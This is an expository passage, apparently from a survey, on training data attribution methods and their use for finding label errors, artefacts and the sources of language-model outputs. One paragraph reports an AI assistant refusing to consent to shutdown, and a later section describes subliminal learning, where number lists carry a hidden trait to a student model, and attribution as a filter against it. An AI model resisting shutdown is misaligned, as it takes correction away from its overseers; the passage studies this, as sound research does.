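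Checking the examples with the highest loss would be simpler, but a wrong label can pull the model towards itself and so hide its own error. Take the three-point line again, and suppose the third point should have been (3, 3), so that (3, 6) is a labelling mistake. With half the squared error as the loss, the scores are:

| Point | Loss | Estimated self-influence | Actual rise in its loss after removal |
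|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| (2, 2) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| (3, 6) | 0.57 | 0.74 | 3.93 |

Someone who checked the point with the highest loss first would start with (2, 2), which is labeled correctly. Self-influence ranks the mislabeled point first, because a line fitted to only the other two points would miss it badly.

Koh and Liang compared three ways to choose which emails to check for wrong labels in a spam filter's training set of 4,147 emails. They flipped a random 10% of the labels and simulated a reviewer who worked down a list of the emails, correcting each flipped label they reached. Over 40 repetitions, ranking by self-influence worked better than ranking by loss or checking emails at random. A reviewer who checked 415 emails at random would find about 41 of the roughly 415 wrong labels.

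This has become a standard test for attribution methods. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) mislabels 10% of the training data, and *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) flips 20% of the labels in five text datasets. Both score a ranking by the probability that a random mislabelled example ranks above a random clean one. On handwritten digits with 20% wrong labels, the method in *f-INE* (2025) did about as well as TracIn and beat influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85%. TRAK had been among the best of the faster methods at predicting the effect of retraining, so a developer should choose a method by how well it does on the intended task.

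Randomly flipped labels are probably easier to find than real mistakes. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) tested four ways of turning TracIn scores into warnings about training examples, using three image datasets and three tabular datasets. Self-influence worked well when more than 10% of the labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the classes. None of the four could find anomalous examples, such as pictures of clothing in a set of handwritten digits. The researchers also used the number of planted errors to decide how far down the list to look, and a developer with real data wouldn't know that number.

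Human annotators tend to confuse particular classes. If they label a hundred wolves as huskies, removing any one of those examples changes little, because the model still learns the error from the other 99. Self-influence would then be low for the mistakes that matter most. Myrtakis and colleagues cite evidence that such errors can cut accuracy by up to about 20% when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

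Adding up influence over many outputs can also hide a problem. One of the four methods sums a training example's influence on a set of validation examples. If the training example lowers the loss on one validation example by 5 and raises it on another by 5, the total is zero, and the training example looks harmless despite strongly affecting both.

A valuable example can also have high self-influence. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) tests the score as a way to find training examples that go against a bias in the data. If nearly every fish photograph shows blue water, a photograph of a fish on a wooden deck may get a high score, as a mislabelled one would. A developer who deleted everything with a high score could remove the photographs that train the model not to rely on water. This is a good reason to have a person inspect the list, as *Revisiting Data Attribution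 for Influence Functions* also proposes. However, in these tests a program did the checking, using a record of which labels were wrong, so they don't measure how many errors a person would recognise.

### Finding a pattern across many texts

A data artefact is harder to spot than a wrong label, because every example that contains it may have the right label. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov looked for an artefact in BERT, a language model they had trained on 10,000 sentence pairs to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. Other researchers had suggested that models take a shortcut on this task by answering "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words.

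The researchers first checked whether the influence estimates were meaningful for this kind of network. They removed a tenth of the training data, retrained the model with five random seeds and measured how its confidence in the original outputs changed. They did the same for a second model that classified the sentiment of film reviews.

| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, sentiment | Change in confidence, sentence pairs |
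|---|---|---|
| 10% that most supported the output | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| 10% that most opposed it | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| 10% with the least influence | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| Random 10% | −1.7% | +0.1% |

The supporting examples clearly mattered more than random ones, though each row removes 1,000 examples at once, far more than a developer would read.

Han and colleagues then examined a pair of sentences stating that a secretary encouraged a manager, the first in the passive voice and the second in the active. BERT correctly answered that the second follows from the first. The most influential training pairs were about other subjects, such as price caps and a president's mother, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words. These examples suggest that BERT got the right answer by matching words and had not necessarily learned how the passive works, a possible fault that the correct answer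 alone would not have revealed.

To measure the pattern, they plotted each training pair's word overlap against its influence and fitted a curve. A high coefficient means that overlap is concentrated among the most influential pairs, both supporting and opposing. The coefficient averaged about 0.0033 for test pairs written to provoke the shortcut, whether BERT answered "yes" or "no", and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs, so the shortcut seems to matter much less in ordinary text. When they added "not" to the second sentence of the specially written pairs, the coefficient fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, and negation became more common among the influential pairs.

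Han and colleagues describe a shared pattern like this as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it. If most of the training data had high word overlap, most of the influential pairs would too, whatever the model had learned. A developer should at least compare the top of the list with a random sample from the same data. Han and colleagues also knew which pattern to measure and had test sentences designed to expose it, so they were testing a suspicion they already had.

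The same experiments compared influential examples with highlighted words, which raises the question of whether developers should use both. For sentiment, the two kinds of explanation agreed. When Han and colleagues deleted the word that most supported an output, only 65% of the ten or so most influential training examples stayed the same, compared with 84% when they deleted a word of middling importance. For sentence pairs, deleting the word that most opposed the output changed the examples most. Only 33% stayed the same, compared with 46% after deleting the most supportive word.

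This disagreement makes sense, because word overlap is a relation between two sentences, which no single highlighted word can show. Highlights may be enough to find a fault caused by one suspicious word, and influential examples could then help check whether the training data contain the same cue. For a fault that involves several words together, the examples are probably more helpful than highlights. Han and colleagues did not test whether people who see both kinds of explanation find more artefacts than people who see only one.

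### Looking for a fault nobody has named

Developers often receive a model without knowing what might be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations in this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models with known faults and hid the fault from some of the people who judged the models. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The models for hand X-rays sorted the images into five age groups.

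The researchers created each fault by adding one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes and counted how many the model then placed in the class paired with that signal. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of the images switched class in this way, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every combination of signal and class.

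When the test image contained the signal, training images with the same signal took up a larger share of the top places in the influence rankings of faulty models than in those of sound models. This held for the tag, the stripes and the blur. But someone has to choose such a test image and then notice what the top images have in common, which is hard when the signal is a slight blur.

A small calculation shows why the choice of test image matters. Suppose a hand X-ray has an embedding of two numbers, one for the maturity of the bones and one for the tag. If the residuals are equal in size, a TracIn score for the last layer depends, apart from its sign, on the product of the two embeddings. Take an older child's X-ray without a tag, with the embedding (3, 0), and compare it with two training images:

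| Test image | Older child without a tag (3, 0) | Younger child with a tag (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a tag (3, 0) | 9 | 3 |
| Same image with a tag (3, 4) | 9 | 19 |

For the untagged image, the other older child ranks first and nothing looks wrong. Adding the tag moves the tagged younger child to first place, even though the bones are the same. A developer could look through hundreds of untagged images without finding this clue.

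Test data from the same hospital would probably include some tagged images, but those could falsely reassure the developer. Developers can judge a ranking by the share of top examples that belong to the test image's true class. If only the younger children's X-rays carry the tag, every tagged training image has the same label. For a tagged X-ray of a younger child, a model that matches tags will therefore produce a list made up almost entirely of younger children. A sound model that compares bones might include a few children from the next age group and get a lower share. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this measure can give "illusory confidence" in a faulty model. On images without the signal, they found no significant difference in the measure between faulty and sound models.

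They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, a ranking of influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept named in advance. The table gives the median ratings.

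| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw influential training images gave both the faulty model and the sound model a median rating of 3, so the images did not help them tell the two apart. People without explanations gave the faulty model a 4, so the images may have made people more cautious. A warning about spurious signals did not change these medians. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale.

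Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The influence estimates also came from a simpler model trained to imitate the original network, and the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. Better estimates might have produced more revealing images. Many participants had never built a model, and a radiologist or an experienced developer might notice more. Still, this is the most direct test described here of whether influential examples expose an unknown fault, and the examples did not expose it even to people who knew a fault was possible.

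The heat maps had the opposite problem in separate computer tests. They often marked the tag on a tagged image even when the model was sound and ignored the tag. Tests of an explanation method therefore have to include sound models as well as faulty ones, because a method that indicates a fault in every model would do well on faulty models alone.

### What developers want from training examples

Attribution researchers have mostly tried to estimate more accurately how removing one training example would change the loss on one output, but when asked, developers said they wanted something else.

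In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Elisa Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health care, recruitment and self-driving cars. Six were developers and four used the systems in their jobs. None had heard of training data attribution. The users had little interest in training data or no time for it, and a doctor called looking at it a luxury. The developers spent much of their time on data and were more hopeful. However, one doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative and wanted to see whole collections of relevant data instead.

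All six developers had trouble with missing data or missing labels, but only two mentioned wrong labels, the fault that most tests of attribution methods use. Others described dates that a program had read as ordinary numbers, outdated records, and differences between the training data and the data the model later received. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers used explanation tools mainly when a ready-made library was available, so a better method could go unused if it is hard to install.

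*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* builds on the same interviews and adds the study with 31 people who had developed models. They imagined working on an app that identifies birds and another that scores loan applicants. For each app, a mock-up of a debugging tool showed them one wrong output and the training examples most relevant to it. They could choose whether relevance meant the effect of removing an example, changing its label, or giving it ten times the weight, which stood in for collecting more data like it. They could also choose how to measure the effect and how many examples to see.

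Ten examples, the most the tool allowed, was the preferred number in 64% of cases, and nobody chose one or two. Participants said that a group gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their own idea of its cause, though some wanted it kept short enough to manage. No definition of relevance was a clear favourite. The researchers sorted the choices and comments into the kinds of information that people wanted:

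| What the developer wants to know | Times it came up |
|---|---|
| Which single example would most change the loss on this output if removed | 0 |
| Which group of examples would do so | 11 |
| What kind of data the training set lacks | 26 |
| Which examples would matter if they had another label | 14 |
| Which examples lie behind a group of similar errors | 4 |

A standard ranked list answers the question in the first row. Developers more often began with a guess about the cause, such as too little variety in the photographs of one species, and wanted the tool to show whether more photographs would help. Some also wanted to know whether a change that fixed one of the model's errors would worsen its other outputs, which they can't learn from a score for a single output. Others pointed out that one wrong output may be part of a wider problem. Grouping errors by the training examples that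 influenced them, as described earlier, comes closer to addressing that concern.

Letting developers choose between removing an example and giving it extra weight may change less than it seems to. Influence functions extrapolate linearly, so the estimated effect of counting an example ten times (a weight change of +9/n) is always −9 times the estimated effect of removing it (−1/n). The same examples therefore appear in both lists with opposite signs, although retraining the model could give different results.

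The study recorded what its 31 participants preferred, which may not be what would help them most. They were using an unfamiliar mock-up, and some tried every setting and submitted the one with the largest gain in accuracy. The study can't show that groups of examples, or hints about missing data, would help developers find more faults. But the request for missing data is relevant to the hospital model, whose fault was that 20 children were missing from its data.

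## Tracing language-model outputs to training text

The developers in those experiments could search all of a model's training data and retrain the model to check a suspicion, but developers usually can't do either with a large language model.

### What changes with scale

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns first from a huge collection of text (pretraining) and then from a much smaller set of example conversations (fine-tuning). The training data of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

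Retraining a large language model just to find out what one document did is too expensive. Calculating a gradient for every document avoids retraining, but it takes about as much computation as another full pass through the data. Companies often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it, and the public summaries the EU requires don't list individual documents. The OLMo models are popular for this kind of research because their training data is public.

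### Influence functions for billions of parameters

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to a model with 52 billion. The main obstacle was the Hessian, a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. The paper approximates it with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each layer with two small tables, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. The two tables have a million entries each, and a correction step adds another million.

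They also calculated each training gradient once and compared it with dozens of outputs at the same time. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, usually at least 10 million passages. They tested the estimates against the target Bae and colleagues had proposed, not against retraining from scratch. EK-FAC matched that target about as well as a much slower solver, so its scores estimate what would happen if someone edited the finished model.

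Even the highest scores were small. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight outputs that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. An influence of 0.1 makes a hundred-token answer about 11% more likely, or about 0.1% per token. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. But 1% of five million passages is 50,000, so a user who reads the top five sees almost none of the passages that shaped the answer.

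The top passages can still be revealing. In one test, the answer being traced was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages included one about Anglican bishops and one about Israeli politics, which shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues think this supports the idea that the assistant was imitating characters in its training data. They consider it only weak evidence against planning, because influence on a planning ability could be spread over so many passages that none stands out.

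These passages also explain a different model from the one that refused, which was fine-tuned and larger than any of the four the researchers studied. The researchers calculated influence only for pretraining and only for some of the model's layers. They usually left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens because these often looked irrelevant, though they didn't know whether such scores were errors or real effects. Leaving them out makes the lists more convincing to readers but not necessarily more faithful to the model.

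### Storing gradients for later questions

A developer who wants to ask many questions about the same data can calculate the training gradients once, compress them and store them. Loading them then becomes the bottleneck. In one test in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), loading accounted for 96% of the running time of an earlier method called LoGRA.

The gradient for one layer is a table of numbers with a lot of regularity, so LoRIF stores it as the product of one column and one row. A 100 by 100 table then takes up 200 numbers instead of 10,000. LoRIF also approximates the Hessian using only the main directions in which the gradients vary. The space this saves allows LoRIF to start from less compressed gradients, which improves the estimates.

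Retraining a large model repeatedly is impractical, so Li and colleagues used a tail-patch score. They trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the output became. The times in the table are for 1,000 outputs.

| Model and method | Storage | Time | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55% |
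| OLMo 3, LoRIF, small version | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50% |
| OLMo 3, LoRIF, large version | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99% |
| Apertus (70 billion parameters), LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.18% |
| Apertus, LoRIF, large version | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.39% |

This is a big improvement in speed and storage, but the top examples still have only slight effects. On GPT-2 small, an old model that Li and colleagues had enough compute to retrain, LoRIF's best linear datamodeling score was 0.34. EK-FAC scored 0.39 but took 20 hours instead of about five minutes. Both scores are far below the near-perfect ones that exact methods reach on small fine-tuning sets.

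The large-model experiments also covered only fine-tuning data, up to 3.8 million examples. If each of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion training documents needed as much storage as an example in the large Apertus test, the stored gradients would take up about 1.2 million gigabytes, and answering the same 1,000 questions would take about eight days on the same equipment. This is a rough calculation, but it shows why nobody offers influence scores for pretraining data beside a chatbot's answers.

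*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that makes two altered copies of a model, one by gradient ascent and one by gradient descent, and compares the loss on training texts under each. This avoids calculating a separate gradient for each training example. The paper reports that the results agree strongly with those from models retrained from scratch.

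### How models seem to learn facts and procedures

Grosse and colleagues examined which training passages most influenced the completion of "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". As a reader would expect, the top passages contained that fact for both their smallest and their largest model.

A training passage had significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. For a translation from English to Mandarin, a passage that gave each English sentence before its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116. When the researchers put the Mandarin first, the influence fell to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of a passage with no English at all. A reader would probably consider the two bilingual passages equally good explanations. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions capture only small changes around the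 finished model, so a model might transfer information from one order to the other during real training in ways these estimates miss.

Other work suggests that the influential documents often don't contain the fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which influential examples supported an answer by shaping the model's general expectations about the entity or the kind of relation. For example, texts that often mention Paris, or that name the capitals of other countries, could make "Paris" a more likely answer to a question about the capital of France. According to the same summary, answers that need knowledge tend to rely on something like memorised documents, while reasoning draws on more general patterns. If this is right, a few documents may explain a factual answer better than they explain a worked solution to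 a maths problem, because the model may have learned the procedure from thousands of unrelated problems.

### Tracing a component instead of an answer

Another option is to trace a particular part of the model to the training data that formed it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) did this for induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. If "Tokovoi" followed "Ivan" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Tokovoi" more likely after the next "Ivan".

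They changed the influence formula by replacing the loss on an answer with a measure of how well the head performs its function, and by including only the head's own parameters. They then scored the training passages from the period when the heads first appear in Pythia, a family of open models. The models they tested had 14 million to 160 million parameters.

To check the scores, they retrained the models over that period. Removing the highest-scoring passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads or temporarily weakened them. Repeating those passages sped up the heads' development, while removing or repeating random passages had little effect. These results are much better evidence than the scores alone, especially since Grosse and colleagues had warned that influence functions of this kind can't model how induction heads form.

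The influential passages were full of repetition. They included LaTeX and XML code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues had a language model extract the patterns and write programs that generated artificial text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the measured strength of the heads by about 10% to 16% compared with ordinary training over the same period. The model's ability to use earlier parts of a long text rose and fell with the strength of the heads.

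No passage was essential, though, because the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the top passages. They also kept developing when the researchers ignored 95% of the training passages during part of this period. Repetitive text therefore speeds up the development of these heads. A user who saw "AczgAczgAczg" beside a chatbot's answer would learn nothing from it. For larger OLMo 2 models, Chen and colleagues could inspect the top passages but not test their effect, because retraining would have taken too much computation.

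### Looking up exact phrases

OLMoTrace avoids gradients and searches for passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It covers all 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data. The search has five steps:

1. **Find the longest exact matches.** The program finds every stretch of the answer that appears in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A match can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
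2. **Keep the rarest ones.** For each match, the program multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, then keeps the matches with the lowest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 matches for an answer of 458 tokens.
3. **Fetch documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents for each match. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
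4. **Merge.** It joins overlapping matches and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
5. **Rank.** It orders the documents by how many informative words they share with the user's question and the model's answer, and uses stronger colours for the more relevant ones.

The second step favours long and unusual phrases. If four words each make up 1% of all text, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻⁸. If two words each make up 0.001%, the product is 10⁻¹⁰, so the shorter phrase ranks higher. Liu and colleagues first kept the longest matches, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

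The first step is fast because the developers sort the training data. They take the text that starts at each position and put all these texts in dictionary order. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, the program finds where the answer from that word onwards would go in this order. The best match must be one of the two neighbours, just as the dictionary word that shares the most opening letters with a misspelt word must be next to where the misspelling would go. A search through trillions of tokens takes about 40 comparisons. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps of the tracing process took an average of 4.46 seconds.

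One human expert rated how relevant the documents were to each conversation, from 0 for the wrong topic to 3 for a direct match. For an early version of the system, the top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o, a language model, rated the early version slightly lower than the expert did. It rated the final version's top document 1.82 and its top five 1.50. A typical top document is therefore on roughly the right topic, though often in a different context from what the user wanted.

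Liu and colleagues suggest using the tool to check facts. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in training documents, and users could often follow a link to the original web page. But the researchers warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or as citations or evidence for it. That warning is easy to miss when a highlighted sentence appears beside an identical one. If a model repeats a common myth, an exact match will be easy to find, and a user who takes it as confirmation will trust the false answer more.

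Exact matching also fails when the model changes a few words. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues tested this with code in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026). They cut fragments from 100,000 pieces of code and replaced some of the repeated names with random strings, as a programmer might rename variables. They compared OLMoTrace's method with their own, HST, which finds 100 candidates by embedding similarity and ranks them by the short character sequences they share with the fragment. In the table, a method scores 100% if it always ranks the true source first and 50% if it always ranks it second.

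| Length of the fragment | OLMoTrace | HST |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

A short fragment rarely contains a renamed variable, so OLMoTrace can match it whole. In a longer fragment, each renamed variable breaks the match into pieces that many other programs also contain. HST's scores seem to come from a mixture of renamed and unchanged code, which may favour HST slightly but could hardly explain a 45-point gap. The fragments came from stored code rather than from a model, so the test shows whether a search can find a known source, not whether a source influenced a model's output.

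### Choosing a handful of documents

Even if a developer had influence scores for every document, users could read only a few documents, and the obvious choice is those with the highest scores. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth tested whether this is a good choice, using a new score for small sets of examples.

The score measures how well the gradients of the chosen examples can rebuild the gradient of the output. Each example gets a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the weighted sum is the reconstruction:

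score = (squared length of the output's gradient) / (squared length of the reconstruction error)

The score uses averages over many outputs and is in decibels, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. At 0 dB, the error is as large as the gradient, so the examples are no better than having none.

Suppose the output has the gradient (3, 4), with a squared length of 25, and we choose only one example, which must have a weight of 1. An example with the gradient (4, 4) leaves an error of (−1, 0), so the score is 25, or 14 dB. An outlier with the gradient (30, −10) leaves an error of (−27, 14), so the score falls to 0.027, or about −16 dB. An example with a gradient of zero scores 0 dB.

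Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 billion to about 1 billion parameters and tried to explain 1,000 outputs using 86,600 training examples. They ranked the examples with three methods. DataInf approximates influence functions, LESS compares gradients, and the third method uses the words that an example shares with the question and answer. The table gives the scores for ten examples.

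| Examples chosen | DataInf | LESS | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 dB | −22.3 dB | 22.2 dB |
| High-ranked and representative | −20.3 dB | −20.2 dB | 30.0 dB |
| Random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 dB | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

With both gradient-based methods, the most influential examples did far worse than random ones. The second row shows the results of combining influence with a coverage formula like the one used earlier for prototypes, which helped, but not enough to beat random selection. Simply choosing examples that share words with the output worked very well.

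This result does not justify showing users the least influential examples, which Schoenegger and Roth argue are the least likely to change the output if removed. The calculation above suggests a simpler reason for these examples' scores. Examples with almost no gradient score about 0 dB whatever they contain, while very large gradients lower the score. The result is still a useful warning that the top of an influence list is full of examples with little specific connection to the output.

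Selecting examples by shared words worked well, but the researchers can't rule out that those examples had little or no influence during training. They also trained the models for one more step on each selection. Across all selections, the score hardly predicted whether the extra step made the original output more likely than a step on random examples did (a correlation of 0.09). Among selections scoring above 0 dB, the correlation was 0.58. The researchers didn't run a user study, and they say one would be needed to show whether such explanations are useful.

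Because the methods agree so little, people acting in bad faith could also choose whichever one supports their claim about which data influenced a model, as Schoenegger and Roth warn in their later comparison of twelve attribution methods.

### Training data with no visible clue

Sometimes a training example changes a model's behaviour even though nothing in the example would tell a reader so. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

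1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student says "cat" much more often than before. A person who read all the training examples would see only lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982".

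The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters, but it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one model, wolves appeared in 8.9% of answers before training. After training with the model's default system prompt, they appeared in up to 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in no more than 19.9% when the researchers replaced or removed it. Subliminal learning may therefore be rare in practice, but even one case is enough to show that reading the data can't rule out an effect.

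Attribution doesn't depend on what the data look like, so it might work where reading the data doesn't. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this on three models, with three animals each, in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). They ranked the number lists by their influence on answers that named the animal, then trained new students on the top-ranked or bottom-ranked lists.

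EK-FAC worked well for a preference for dogs in one model. Training on the top-ranked 30% of the lists produced the full effect, while students trained only on low-ranked lists named dogs less often than the original model did. The separation was weaker for elephants in the same model. In three of the nine combinations, the researchers found no significant difference between EK-FAC's top and bottom tenths of the lists. EK-FAC was more consistent when they scored single tokens and ignored some of them during training, probably because only a few numbers in each list produce the effect. They found no consistent explanation for why it worked in only some cases.

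Even a perfect ranking of training examples would be a strange explanation for a user who asks why the model likes dogs, because it would show them a row of numbers. A caption such as "this example made the answer more likely" could be true, but the user couldn't check it or use it to predict anything else. The developer also has to know which trait to ask about, since the ranking starts from answers about a particular animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes the same weakness in existing ways to prevent subliminal learning, which require knowing the trait in advance.

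### Choosing data for the next model

In a November 2026 position paper that reports no new experiments, Matlin and colleagues argue that developers might get more from attribution by using it to choose training data for future models. Some existing ways to choose data take less compute, such as classifiers that rate the quality of a text, or filters based on how well a small model predicts it. Matlin and colleagues claim that attribution can also explain why some data help. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run that produced it, but a property that the best documents share could help developers choose new data for other models.

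Coalson and colleagues studied toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of training documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. Each document's influence score mixed together the effects of ordinary function words, odd single tokens in harmless texts, and toxic passages. When the researchers separated these and penalised only about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency.

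The example supports looking for the reason behind a score, but Matlin and colleagues point out that it does not settle their own claim. Coalson and colleagues reused tokens from the same collection of text, so nobody knows whether the property they found would help with new data, or whether a simple filter for toxic words would have worked as well.

There are good reasons to doubt that a text's past influence predicts its future usefulness. A model that has already learned a skill gains little from more of the same texts, while texts that had no effect early on may become useful later. Matlin and colleagues also warn that a pattern people can understand isn't necessarily the one the model depended on. They propose a fair test on new data and say their position fails if rules derived from attribution don't outperform less compute-intensive methods given the same total computation, including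 the computation used to discover the rules.

### No tests of whether users benefit

No published experiment appears to measure whether training documents help people understand a language model in any of the three senses used here. Existing evaluations with people mostly measure relevance. Grosse and colleagues had crowdworkers summarise the top passages for seven outputs and describe how each passage related to the output. The workers found most passages relevant. The OLMoTrace ratings came from one expert and then from a language model.

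Li and colleagues used only a language model to judge the examples. It gave LoRIF's top example for OLMo 3 an average rating of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for LoGRA's, and scored more than half of the comparisons as ties. The developer survey in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* didn't involve language models, so its results may not apply to them.

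A reader shown a relevant document may still be unable to predict the model's next answer or notice that the current one is wrong. In the experiments with image classifiers, similar examples often made people more willing to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. Documents that repeat a language model's own words could easily have a stronger effect.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run, because OLMoTrace is public. Researchers could show people a mixture of true and false answers from an OLMo model. One group would see the answers alone, another would also see the matching training documents, and a third would instead see ordinary web pages on the same topic. The researchers would need to report results separately for true and false answers. The web-page group matters because any relevant text might help people check a fact, whether or not the model learned from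 it.
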